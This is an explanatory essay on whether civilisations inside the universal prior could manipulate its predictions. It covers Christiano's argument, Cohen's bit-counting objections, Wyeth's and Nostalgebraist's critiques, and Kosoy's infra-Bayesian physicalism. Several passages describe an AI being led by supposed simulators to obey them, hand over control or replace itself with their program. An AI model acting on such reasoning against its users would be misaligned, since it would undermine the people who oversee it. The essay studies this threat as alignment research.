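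*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks a model whether something is real or fictional and compares the probabilities it gives to the two words. For a direct test, researchers could use the same method to ask whether an observation is genuine, an invented prompt or part of a simulation, and repeat the question with less and less likely observations. This would show how unlikely an observation has to be before the model favours another explanation, and which one it favours.

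## Whether civilisations inside the universal prior could control its predictions

A predictor that considers every process that could have produced its data will give some weight to the possibility that the data come from a simulated camera. Under the universal prior, that weight depends on the lengths of the programs involved. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that simulations could receive most of the weight. He thinks that when someone uses the data to make an important decision, the programs with the most weight may contain other civilisations, and those civilisations may be choosing what the prior predicts.

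In his example, people record a string of bits from a camera, use the universal prior to predict the next bits, and base large economic decisions on the prediction. The honest hypothesis is a program that fits the recorded bits by computing our universe and reading off this camera's output. A manipulating hypothesis is a program that computes some other universe, whose inhabitants have arranged for the program to output the same bits.

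Each program needs an output rule, which specifies the features of the simulated world to read as output. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a restatement of Christiano's argument, Mark Xu gives the example of a rule that outputs a 1 every hour from the year 2100 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could control that program's output. This rule is so long that the program would have hardly any weight, but shorter rules might be controllable in the same way.

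### The argument step by step

Christiano's argument has six steps:

1. Short programs simulate whole worlds. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can already generate worlds with rich physics.
2. Some of these worlds evolve civilisations. If a world is hospitable to life and runs for long enough, beings with preferences will probably come to control most of it.
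3. The civilisations infer that someone may be reading their world's output. They discover that their physics is simple, so a program for their universe has noticeable weight in the universal prior, and anyone who consults the prior is partly consulting them.
4. They find output rules they can influence. They work out the simplest ways to extract bits from their universe, and write messages where those rules would pick them up.
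5. They choose which predictors to target. They search other worlds for people who are using the universal prior to make important decisions, and work out what data those people will have collected.
6. They output correct data first and then deviate where it serves them. Each correct bit eliminates rival programs. When a decision depends on the next bits, the civilisation outputs the ones that lead to the decision it wants.

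Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads needs no extra instructions for the switch, so the switch does not make the program longer. The program consists of some laws of physics and an output rule, and people in the simulated world come up with the plan to be accurate for a while and then mislead. But if only one civilisation in a thousand would act this way, the prior probability of the manipulating hypothesis falls by a factor of 1,000, about as much as if its program were ten bits longer.

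Christiano also argues that the manipulators' share grows as data come in. Let *q* be the distribution of all the data streams, in all worlds, that people feed to the universal prior when something important depends on the answer. A civilisation that imitates *q* gives each stream the probability with which it really occurs. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, none can beat *q* on average across all those users, so the civilisation's weight should tend to rise with each new bit. The AI researcher Michael Cohen, a critic of Christiano's argument, accepts this only for civilisations that control their world's output and use it to imitate *q*, and he thinks these start with very little weight. Christiano suggests a starting weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion, which he considers absurdly high.

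### A civilisation in sixteen bytes

Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why the shortest program that makes a prediction might do so by simulating another universe. The language is like Python, except that the programmer has to type every letter ten times. Python has a command, "exec", that runs any piece of text as an ordinary Python program. The shortest version of nearly any long program in the new language is therefore "exec" with its letters repeated, followed by the rest in normal Python. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, almost no short program would benefit from them.

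A program could predict what a person will type by simulating the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, our universe from its beginning, or another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universal prior favours shorter programs, however long they take to run. A program that simulates our universe may be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the start of the universe can be described much more briefly than the Earth's state at any one moment. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, a program that simulates it might be shorter still.

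To estimate how short such a program could be, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages, and a friend of Xu's says the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life could fit in an eight-by-eight block of cells, which takes 8 bytes at one bit per cell. An output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" takes perhaps 2 more. These add up to 14 bytes, and Xu's final estimate is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

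The 8-byte figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points out that a pattern of 10 live cells can grow for ever, and that a variant of the game has a self-replicating pattern of 12 cells, but a civilisation requires far more than growth and replication. Nobody has shown that any of the 2^64 possible blocks leads to one. The upper end of his range, 8,000 bits, allows for the 8-byte figure being much too low.

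Xu then estimates that it takes a million bytes or more to describe a situation in which someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the universal prior. He concludes that this leaves ample room to specify a civilisation with a motive to interfere. This comparison seems to favour the manipulators too much, because a million bytes is the size of the raw data, and the hypothesis without manipulators might also generate those data from a much shorter program. Xu makes the relevant comparison elsewhere, writing that the manipulators' universe need only be simple relative to other programs that predict equally well.

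### What the anthropic update saves

Much of the honest program consists of instructions for finding the camera. These specify a planet, a device on it, a moment to start recording, and how the device's physical states encode bits. The laws of physics don't distinguish this camera from countless other objects. It is special because somebody is using it to make an important decision, but a program consisting of physical laws and a location does not use that fact.

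Members of the civilisation in a manipulating hypothesis can reason that their output matters only if someone with an important decision to make is using a universal prior in which their universe has a short program. So they ignore all other worlds. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes it as conditioning on the fact that a Solomonoff inductor with a specific prior is receiving the string, which Solomonoff induction can't do by itself.

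The update saves bits in two ways. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so a civilisation can ignore worlds whose machine needs a long program to describe the civilisation's universe. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given civilisation. By ignoring the rest, the civilisation can give each suitable world a million to a billion times as much probability, which saves 20 to 30 bits. The civilisation can also ignore unimportant decisions. If one in a thousand decisions made with the prior is important, this saves another 10 bits.

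*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's explanation of how a civilisation would divide its effort among the remaining targets. The civilisation would pick one at random, favouring those that matter more to it and those whose prior gives more weight to its own universe and output channel. It would then output whatever it expects people to observe there.

The two hypotheses can be compared as follows:

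$$\log_2\frac{W_M}{W_H}=(L_H+C)-(L_M+R+D+\log_2 K)$$

*W*ₘ and *W*ₕ are the weights of the manipulating and honest hypotheses, and *L*ₘ and *L*ₕ are the numbers of bits in the laws of their universes. *C* is the number of bits that locate the camera. *R* is the number of bits in an output rule that the civilisation controls, *D* is the penalty in bits for the possibility that it never tries, and *K* is the number of targets if it picks each with equal probability.

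Suppose the two sets of laws are equally long and locating the camera takes 150 bits. Suppose also that the manipulating hypothesis needs 60 bits for the output rule, 20 for the motive and 30 to pick out this target from a billion. These add up to 110 bits, 40 fewer than the honest hypothesis needs to locate the camera, so the manipulating hypothesis has about a trillion times the weight. If the output rule took 110 bits instead of 60, the honest hypothesis would have about 1,000 times the weight of the manipulating one. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Christiano and Cohen spent most of their exchange on the output rule.

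### Whether a civilisation can guess how its world is read

Cohen starts from the design of a Turing machine. The machine reads random bits from an input tape, does its calculations on work tapes and writes its results to an output tape that it can never read. A simulated world exists on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects it. Its inhabitants therefore could not find out by experiment what the machine is outputting, or whether it is outputting anything.

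Cohen then counts the possible output rules for a small machine with ten internal states, one input tape and two work tapes. At each step, the machine is in one of ten states and reads a 0 or a 1 on each of three tapes, which makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations. In each situation it can output a 0, output a 1 or output nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants know everything about how their own world works, all 3^80 rules are equally likely as far as they can tell, because the instructions for the output tape are independent of the rest. Cohen concludes that they can't do better than chance, however intelligent they are.

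Cohen imagines trying to influence the prior himself. He would like any watchers to believe that virtue is rewarded, and the best plan he can think of is to reward the virtuous people around him in case the watchers see that part of the world. He thinks a civilisation could affect the prior only in this vague way, by changing the large and complex features of its world, which would take a lot of resources.

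Christiano agrees that the inhabitants never get feedback and that any guess about the output rule is probably wrong. But rules that output what a camera records are also rare. None of Cohen's 3^80 rules does this, because a machine needs many more states to find the camera and decode its recordings. Christiano therefore considers all the ways of extending a machine so that it produces output. Most produce garbage, a tiny fraction output what the camera records, and another tiny fraction output something a civilisation could control.

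Suppose that one extension in 2^120 reads off the camera and one in 2^60 reads off the most energetic events in the universe. A civilisation that writes its message in high-energy events will guess correctly for only about one extension in a billion billion, but that is still about a billion billion times as many as read off the camera. The honest hypothesis also gets its weight from a tiny fraction of extensions, so the low odds of a correct guess do not by themselves favour it.

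Christiano adds that a civilisation can ignore the rules that no one could control and target several of the others at once. It might send high-energy photons in a chosen direction, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, and build vast numbers of cameras. Targeting a thousand equally likely rules instead of one saves about 10 bits.

Cohen also points out that for every output rule there is an equally likely one with 0 and 1 swapped. He infers that a civilisation that wants the next bit to be a 1 cannot make that more likely. Christiano's answer seems decisive. If the data so far are 0110 and the civilisation wants the prior to predict a 1, it encodes 01101. If the rule swaps the digits, the output is 10010, which is wrong at the first bit, so that program drops out before it can predict a 0 in the fifth place. The ambiguity halves the weight of both the manipulators and the honest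 hypothesis, since the camera's bits could also be encoded either way round.

Cohen also objects that if a machine took its output from a simple place, such as the one cell that was alive when the grid started, a much simpler machine could have produced the same output. He concludes that a civilisation that matters to anyone should expect the output to come from somewhere complicated. This would hold for a place that nobody touched, but once a civilisation writes camera data there, the output is no longer simple, and there may be no shorter program that produces it. Christiano adds that more of the possible machines take their output from simple places than from complicated ones.

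Cohen later qualified his claim that the inhabitants know nothing. Outputs tend to be simple to describe given the world they come from, so writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in that world makes the machine slightly more likely to output that string. He still considers this a very weak form of control, but he no longer argues that control is impossible, and only the number of bits is in dispute.

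### When the output starts

A simple machine would probably start writing output long before life appeared in its world, so a civilisation there could not change the first bits. Cohen thinks that its members should carry on as normal instead of interfering with the output. If someone is simulating them, their world's output must have matched some real data so far, even though they don't know how, and any interference might spoil the match and end the simulation.

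Christiano is considering rules that have not yet produced any output. He thinks the ordinary history of another universe is much less likely to happen to match what a camera on Earth records. A rule can start its output late without being much longer, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. It could also start when something specific happens, for instance when a pattern that would never occur naturally appears at a certain place. The honest program needs a starting time too, because the camera did not exist for most of our universe's history.

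A civilisation might also be too slow to control the output. In the Game of Life, one of the shortest rules is to read a cell at every step, and perhaps no physical device could change a cell that quickly. Xu suggests that a civilisation could calculate its whole message in advance and broadcast it quickly later. If its physics rules that out, it would use the simplest channel it can control.

Christiano also does not think the inhabitants need to fear for their survival, because in his account no one runs their program. They appear in someone's reasoning about what the universal prior would predict. Cohen nevertheless estimates that, of every 32 civilisations that try to influence their world's output, 31 would do so to keep being simulated and only one to mislead anybody.

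### Acting with one per cent probability

Most members of a civilisation may see better uses for its resources than trying to control the prior's predictions. In Christiano's account, this hardly matters, because the civilisation can decide at random whether to try. If it tries with a probability of 1%, it uses on average 1% of the resources an attempt requires, and its weight in the prior falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

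Cohen objects that this doesn't make a bad deal worthwhile. If a pair of shoes costs $100 and isn't worth that much to him, he could buy it with a probability of 1% and spend an average of $1, but he would also get an average of only a hundredth of a pair. He thinks Christiano is replacing the decisions of rational agents with coin tosses whenever it suits the argument.

Christiano replies that the manipulators' influence shrinks more slowly than their weight. If they have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they determine 99.9% of the prediction. Halving their weight leaves them with 99.8%. If they act with a probability of only 1%, which cuts the resources they expect to use by 99%, they still have ten times the weight of the honest hypothesis and determine 91% of the prediction.

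This reply is sound only if the rest of the argument has already given the manipulators much more weight than the honest hypothesis, so that losing 7 bits matters little. If the two start with equal weight, acting with a probability of 1% reduces the manipulators' share from half to about 1%, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is nearly exact. The same is true if the manipulators are competing with other civilisations of similar weight.

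### A ledger of bits

Cohen's other main objection accepts that the anthropic update is powerful but holds that making it does not require a civilisation. A program could search the worlds in the universal prior for data that people use to make important decisions, and output those data with their usual weights. This program would in effect be a better version of the honest hypothesis, because it would get the same advantage from the update as the manipulators but would never deviate from the data, since it contains no one who plans to.

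Christiano had considered such a competitor in 2016 and thought it would be long, because describing the universal prior inside one of its own programs takes more bits than describing the simplest universes. Cohen replies that a civilisation faces the same difficulty, and that simple computations should arise in simple worlds about as readily as life does. Another participant in the discussion argued that if predicting a string is so useful, there must be a simple reason why, and so a short honest program that predicts it. Christiano answered that a camera that guides a robot is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. He also agreed that the whole question depends on such constants.

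After a long exchange, Cohen wrote down rough estimates, which make it possible to set out a ledger:

| Entry | Honest hypothesis | Manipulating hypothesis | Agreed or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world with life in it | Laws of our universe | Laws of any universe with life (Cohen: about 18 bits) | Agreed that both need it; the sizes are guesses |
| Getting the data out of that world | Location of one camera | A rule that the civilisation controls (Cohen: about 40 bits, later 25) | Disputed; Christiano thinks the camera takes far more |
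| Starting late enough | Moment when the recording begins | No output before the civilisation exists (Cohen: about 18 bits) | Disputed; Christiano counts it on both sides |
| Wanting to interfere | Nothing | Imitating important data, then deviating (Cohen: about 15 + 5 bits) | Disputed; Christiano finds 20 bits surprisingly high but defensible |
| Choosing this camera among the targets | Covered by the camera's location | Logarithm of the number of targets | Agreed |
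| Replacing the location with a search for important data | Cohen: about 30 bits, plus the choice of target | Not needed | Disputed; Christiano thinks some search for a civilisation's signals would be shorter |

The choice of target takes the same number of bits for Cohen's search program as for the manipulators, so it cancels out. His first estimates for the remaining entries total 96 bits for the manipulating hypothesis and 30 for the search program. The difference of 66 bits favours the honest search program by a factor of about 70 billion billion. His later figure for the output rule reduces the difference to 51 bits, or about 2 quadrillion to 1.

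Cohen also gave wide ranges around these central figures. At the extremes, the manipulators' entries total only 47 bits and the search program takes 100, which would give the manipulators far more weight in the prior. He expects his errors to be correlated, which makes this combination unlikely, but his ranges allow it.

Christiano replied that if the honest side may search many worlds for important data, a manipulating program may also search many worlds for a signal that a civilisation could produce if it tried. This search would replace the separate entries for life, a late start and a controllable rule. Christiano thinks it extremely likely that some such signal is easier to specify than "data that someone uses for an important decision". Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. He also noted that a search for signals needs some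 way to combine or choose between them, and to translate them into bits.

If the search for signals takes 20 bits, 10 fewer than the search for important data, and the motive takes another 20, the manipulators' total is 40 bits. The honest side's total is 30, so it is still ahead by about 1,000 to 1. But Christiano points out that the search could look for a feature that hardly ever occurs unless someone creates it on purpose. Most worlds found this way would already contain civilisations that want to interfere. If this saved all 15 bits for imitating important data, the manipulators' total would fall to 25 and they would be ahead by 32 to 1.

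So a plausible change to a single entry reverses the result, and no one has written any of these programs to measure its length. Christiano's replies seem to refute Cohen's argument that the inhabitants could never exert precise control. Cohen's search program is harder to answer, because honest programs would still outweigh manipulative ones even if civilisations can do everything Christiano describes. The exchange makes it plausible that manipulators control some share of the universal prior's predictions about important data, but it does not establish that they control most of it.

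### What the manipulators have to want

The argument assumes very little about the manipulators' values. They must care about what happens in worlds other than their own, or they would have no reason to try to influence the predictions. They must also want something different from what the user of the prior wants, or their interference would do the user no harm. They need not be cruel or hostile, and they might be interested in humans only as people who are about to make a decision. Christiano expects some civilisations to give accurate predictions for ever.

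In one of his illustrations, a civilisation discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states can generate its entire physics. Its members don't regard such machines as especially natural or meaningful, but they know from studying many other civilisations that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They take their physics as a clue that they may exist only in someone's reasoning about such a prior, and they come to care about that person's world, which they consider more real or more important than their own. Xu describes the more practical motive of gaining resources. If people used the prior to decide what program to write next, a civilisation could get them to write one that served its values, or even recreated its members on Earth.

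Xu doubts that civilisations with different aims would cancel each other out, because weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight and opposed aims, he suggests, each could try to control the predictions with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the resources on average. Christiano thinks they would more likely strike a bargain without communicating, each by predicting what the others would accept, which is known as acausal trade. He admits that few people share his confidence in such bargains.

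He also has an argument that does not depend on cooperation. If hardly any civilisations are manipulating the prior, a newcomer can gain a lot of influence with few resources, so more civilisations have a reason to try. This stops being worthwhile only when manipulators already have most of the weight. The argument depends on an attempt taking few resources compared with what it could gain, and critics have questioned whether any civilisation would have enough resources to simulate so many others.

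Christiano's own main doubt is whether the manipulators would have a motive. Since nobody runs their program, they gain only if the user of the prior reasons about them well enough for their decision to affect the prediction. If the user can't tell whether they would carry out the plan, the prediction will be the same either way, and the manipulators would have no reason to carry it out.

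## Whether the universal-prior argument describes an error or a correct belief

To manipulate the universal prior, a civilisation has to work out who is using it and what those people will observe. That may be impossible, because no program can compute the universal prior. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this objection in August 2024, in one of ten posts listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a forum index of the debate. Other critics grant that a civilisation could manipulate the prior, but deny that the resulting prediction would be a mistake, or think a sensible agent would ignore it.

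### Simulating people who use an uncomputable prior

The exact universal prior is uncomputable, so a civilisation inside a program cannot simulate people who use it. If the people it wants to influence use a computable approximation, the civilisation can simulate them, but then its plans concern the approximation, and its influence over the exact prior may not extend to the approximation.

Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to doubt that it would. The first is that people who have to wait for an answer prefer fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe before predicting one bit from a camera would have almost no weight in a prior that penalises running time. The second is that the civilisation would have to simulate itself. The users' procedure runs many programs, one of which contains the civilisation, so the simulation contains a copy of the civilisation running the same simulation,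 and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the simulation shows the procedure reading the civilisation's output, the civilisation has already produced that output and can't change it.

The usual reply is that controlling a procedure can take much less computing power than carrying it out. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess, without simulating the government, what makes officials trust an adviser. The other nine can make the same guesses, but one of the ten still ends up more trusted than the rest. Similarly, suppose that several people know different measurements of a pyramid, and everyone knows which measurements each person has. A good geometer can work out, without modelling anyone's thoughts, who can calculate the volume. A civilisation might likewise reason about what kinds of people use such priors without simulating them.

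This reply works only if the civilisation can predict the data more efficiently than the procedure it is trying to influence. If that procedure already makes the best possible use of its computing power, no program inside it can do better, including one that contains a civilisation. Real procedures are rarely that efficient, so there is probably some room for improvement. But nobody has shown that a program could simulate a civilisation and its universe and still predict the data more efficiently than the procedure does.

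Running time is a bigger obstacle here than program length. A computer made of all 10^80 or so atoms in the visible universe could test about 10^241 programs if each atom tested one program per Planck time (the shortest interval that physicists consider meaningful) for 10^110 years. That covers every program up to about 800 bits. Xu's guess for a civilisation and its output rule was 128 bits, so the computer would reach that program early. But it could not run the program for the vast number of steps that life needs to evolve.

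Defenders of the argument often set such limits aside and assume that the civilisation approximates the prior well. Nostalgebraist objects that a small error can change the whole answer. For example, even very slight friction makes a thin layer of air cling to a wing, so engineers who leave friction out get the forces on the wing wrong. Each simulated copy of the civilisation has to use a cruder approximation than the civilisation simulating it, and nobody knows what happens after many layers.

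Chess programs give some reason for optimism about this, because a program that looks a few moves ahead and then assumes random play can choose good moves even though its opponent is reasoning about it in turn. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle also lets programs query the behaviour of other programs that use the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. If a civilisation did the opposite of whatever the oracle predicted, the oracle's answers would be random and the civilisation could not send a message. If the civilisation had 2^100 possible messages and only two were consistent with the oracle's prediction, the prediction would still provide 99 bits of information about the message. It is unknown which of these cases resembles Christiano's, and the participants in that discussion ended by asking for a mathematical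 model that none of them had.

### Prediction with a time limit

One way to avoid uncomputability is to give equal weight to every program that is at most *N* bits long and finishes within *T* steps. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* favours this version because it keeps the main guarantee of Solomonoff induction. If a program in the set predicts the data well and its shortest description is *K* bits long, the combined prediction's total loss over the sequence will exceed that program's by at most about *K* bits, where loss is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

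This guarantee does not rule out manipulators. If *K* is 100, it allows a total loss of 100 bits. Giving the truth a probability of only 1 in 1,000 on one decisive occasion adds about 10 bits of loss. A program could predict perfectly for years, mislead its user once at a moment it chooses, and stay well within the limit. Another commenter offered to pay about $400 for a convincing explanation of why such guarantees would exclude programs with goals of their own.

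The time limit changes who the manipulators could be. Simulating our own universe takes so much computation that a limit of *T* steps would usually exclude it, along with any other universe large enough to evolve life. The remaining programs are compact methods of prediction. One of them might have goals, but it would be a small artificial mind rather than a distant civilisation.

### If most such observers really are simulated

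Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for a different reason. He thought the universal prior was a sound way to form beliefs. He reasoned that if it gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose makers will interfere, people should give that possibility the same weight, and an AI that does so is not the victim of an attack.

He calls the world of the person using the prior Predictoria, and the manipulators' world Adversaria. The researcher Wei Dai had challenged him with a case in which both worlds have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. Adversaria's inhabitants build a trillion full-scale physical copies of Predictoria and hide tiny robots in them that can alter crucial events. The program for the real Predictoria contains the laws, its starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for one copy contains the same laws, Adversaria's starting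 conditions and a pointer to that copy. It doesn't have to describe the copying technology, because that develops as Adversaria evolves. If the two programs are about equally long, the copies together greatly outweigh the original.

Dai adds that the copies need not lose weight as the real Predictoria goes on observing nothing unusual. After altering one copy, the simulators can stop it and reuse its computing power to start a new copy from an unaltered one. Wyeth replies that each hypothesis of this kind also has to specify when the simulators interfere. Only about a thousand moments have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, and about a million have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments with short descriptions must become rare as history goes on. An observer in Predictoria should eventually learn that no one is going to interfere, but that could take a very long time, and important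 decisions may come up before then.

Wyeth also denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies their weight by a trillion. Each copy needs a label to single it out, and the description-length rule reduces each copy's weight for that label, which cancels the gain from having more copies.

At a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, the researcher Sam Eisenstat finally convinced him that the universal prior leaves out something people know, which is that anyone who makes inferences about a universe is part of it. The universal prior gives no extra weight to hypotheses on which somebody is using the data to make predictions. It treats such data no differently from a record of events inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to locate a predictor, while the manipulators get most of that information from the anthropic update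 without using bits.

In the earlier example, the honest hypothesis needed 150 bits to locate the camera, while the manipulating hypothesis needed only 110. Suppose that 60 of the 150 bits only specify that the camera supplies a predictor. If an agent takes this fact as given, the honest hypothesis needs only 90 bits. It goes from being about a trillion times less likely than the manipulating hypothesis to about a million times more likely. The same correction does little for the manipulating hypothesis, because the manipulators were already targeting only people who use the prior.

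This seems a good answer to the claim that the belief is simply correct. The claim relies on the universal prior's weights as the standard of correctness, but those weights suit an observer that doesn't know it is an observer. An agent could still have better grounds for the same belief. Suppose simulators in many simple universes had a reason to prefer one exact value for some constant of physics, our universe had that value, and nothing else explained it. An AI that concluded it was probably in a simulation would then be reasoning well, and its users would have the same evidence.

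Wyeth compares the manipulating hypothesis to an argument for the existence of God. A person who thinks of the mind as separate from the physical world is surprised to be a thinking being and not a rock. This would be less surprising if a thinking creator had taken a personal interest in them, so the person tries to work out what the creator wants. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to reject such reasoning on grounds of simplicity, but he now believes it would give the reasoning more weight than people should.

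Wyeth still has many of his doubts. For the argument to work, Adversaria has to be simple and to evolve intelligent life by itself, because a program with intelligence written into it could find the decision-makers in Predictoria more directly. Life has to appear early, since a pointer to a very late time might be long, as the researcher Abram Demski noticed. Adversaria's inhabitants need a lot of computing power and must care about worlds they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other manipulators whose worlds they cannot fully model. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its users must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice", and is unsure whether the question matters for AI at all.

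### Refusing to be influenced

A commenter on Wyeth's post treats the problem as one of decision theory rather than belief. Manipulators simulate an agent only if they expect to gain influence over it. An agent that would never do what they want gives them no reason to run the simulation, so it can conclude that the simulation does not exist. This resembles refusing to pay blackmailers so that nobody has a reason to send threats.

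Another commenter replies that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that it gets this model from its prior. The agent might not recognise that it is being manipulated, because its world model could begin to predict, without involving simulators, that all but one of the available actions will end in disaster. To discount that prediction, the agent would have to distrust its own beliefs, and that distrust would come from the same prior. The first commenter answers that the agent should calculate what would follow if its choice took no account of the simulation, but neither commenter could say exactly what that calculation involves.

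The reply holds for agents whose world model is a black box. An AI that reasons explicitly about manipulators is in a better position, because it can see where the prediction comes from and how refusing would change the manipulators' incentives. Decision theory does not help a system that only makes predictions, because such a system chooses no actions.

An agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, can still end up doing what simulators want. It doesn't bargain with distant worlds, because nothing it does can cause anything there. Wyeth says that such an agent cares only about the universe it believes it is in, but it may believe that it is in a simulation. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of this and expects one unit of reward from its simulators if it obeys them. Obeying then brings 0.999 units on average. If it is actually in the real world, it gets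 no reward for obeying and loses something it values. Since the chance of this is only 0.1%, the agent should obey unless the loss would be more than 999 units.

Wyeth expects experience to correct such an agent when the promised rewards fail to arrive. This works for repeated small favours, but a single demand to hand over control would leave no chance to learn. He points out that threats are harder to test than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had refused.

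Nostalgebraist suggests a more general reason why nobody might bother to manipulate the prior. If everyone is trying to work out which program contains their own world, potential manipulators are also potential victims. A civilisation that reasons like its victims can expect that if it manipulates them, others like it will manipulate it. They would all do better to leave the prior alone, and then everyone could safely use it. This argument requires manipulators and victims to reason alike. A powerful civilisation that had never thought about such matters would still be worth manipulating, and so would an AI built with a prior it could not revise.

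### Rival manipulators

Another objection is that manipulators from many worlds would want different things, so each would have too little influence to matter. That may be true of each one, but the honest hypothesis would not necessarily regain the influence they lose.

Suppose that a thousand manipulating hypotheses and the honest one all have equal weight, so each determines about 0.1% of the prediction. If 500 of the manipulating hypotheses give a probability of 100% that the next bit is a 1, the other 500 give 0%, and the honest hypothesis gives 99%, the overall probability of a 1 is 50.05%. The manipulating hypotheses have cancelled each other out, but the user has learned almost nothing from the data.

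Rivalry among the manipulators does help if the user can wait. Once the true bit appears, the 500 who were wrong drop out, and the honest share doubles to 0.2%. After ten such disputes, the honest share would be about half. However, the manipulators have no reason to fight over bits that the user can check, and would disagree only over a decision that cannot be reversed. Dilution might also discourage them from trying, but Christiano argued that the incentive to try disappears only when manipulators already have most of the weight. They also might not cancel out, since Wyeth thinks such civilisations could have enough in common to push in the same direction.

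### Kosoy's diagnosis

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks the problem comes from the rules that connect a world to an agent's inputs, which she calls bridge rules in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Physicists can state an elegant theory of quantum fields, but it doesn't specify what a camera will show when someone turns it two degrees to the right. An agent that judges hypotheses by how well they predict its own inputs therefore needs both the laws of physics and an extremely complicated translation from fields into pixels. Kosoy calls such agents Cartesian, because they treat themselves as separate from the world they observe.

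She illustrates the resulting errors with an example in which someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of physics changes whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because one camera has no special role in the laws of nature. But for a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of its inputs.

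Manipulators can exploit the same flaw. If they write their output in something like the spins of electrons, their bridge rule is much shorter than the one for a real camera. Saving 100 bits multiplies the odds of their hypothesis over the honest one by 2^100, or about 10^30. They can then predict something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a program of their choosing, and something horrible if it does not. The AI finds out that the prediction was false only after replacing itself.

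Kosoy does not think this depends on the details of Solomonoff induction. In her view, an agent is exposed if it prefers simple explanations, describes the world from the standpoint of its own inputs, and can reason well enough about which civilisations exist in simple universes. She proposes removing the second condition, because any powerful agent needs a preference for simplicity and it would be dangerous to rely on an AI being unable to do this reasoning.

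### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, set out a decision theory for agents that look for themselves inside the world. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the agent chooses the action *a* whose expected utility *U* is highest under the least favourable distribution μ in the set *C*:

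$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U\mid a]$$

The set represents things the agent can't give even a rough probability. Suppose the agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a regular pattern, and the agent knows nothing about the bits on odd days. If it treats odd days as fair coin tosses when they are really two-thirds zeros, the mismatch can prevent it from learning the pattern on even days. An agent that allows for every possible distribution on odd days avoids this problem.

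A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of computer programs together. The agent uses an operation called the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe is running. The operation compares how the world would look if a given program had one output or another. The universe is running the program if the two worlds are clearly different, but the agent has no reason to think so if they are the same.

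The agent applies this test to its own source code. To decide whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it imagines its program receiving a red room as input and raising its left hand, then imagines it raising its right hand instead. If the hypothesis implies that the world would differ between these cases, then the agent is seeing a red room somewhere in that world. The hypothesis needs no separate rule about where the camera is. The test only works if the agent represents uncertainty about its own output with sets of probability distributions. With ordinary probabilities, the test implies that the universe is running nearly every program.

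The number of copies makes no difference to such an agent. Kosoy tells Filan that "number of copies" has no clear meaning, since it is hard to say whether there are one or two copies on two servers side by side, or on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. In the earlier example, a physicalist agent would ask only whether each world runs its program on the evidence it has. Worlds A and B both do, so the nine simulated copies in B don't matter, and simulators gain nothing by running more.

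The manipulators might still gain from having simpler physics. If we no longer count the bits for the camera's location and the output rule in the earlier example, the manipulators still need 50 bits for their motive and choice of target, while the honest hypothesis needs none. The honest hypothesis then gets more weight in the prior, unless the laws of the manipulators' universe are more than 50 bits shorter than ours. Kosoy therefore claims only that manipulating hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage, not that they disappear.

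A smaller advantage for the manipulators would make other precautions workable. An AI could stop and ask for help whenever any hypothesis above a certain probability disagrees with its plan. If the manipulators are ahead by 100 bits, the honest hypothesis has a probability of about 10^−30, and an AI that stopped for anything so improbable would never act. If they are ahead by 10 bits, the honest hypothesis has a probability of about 0.1%, so an AI with a threshold of 0.01% would stop when that hypothesis disagreed. One critic doubts that removing bridge rules would reduce the advantage this much, because the manipulators also benefit from concentrating on important decisions.

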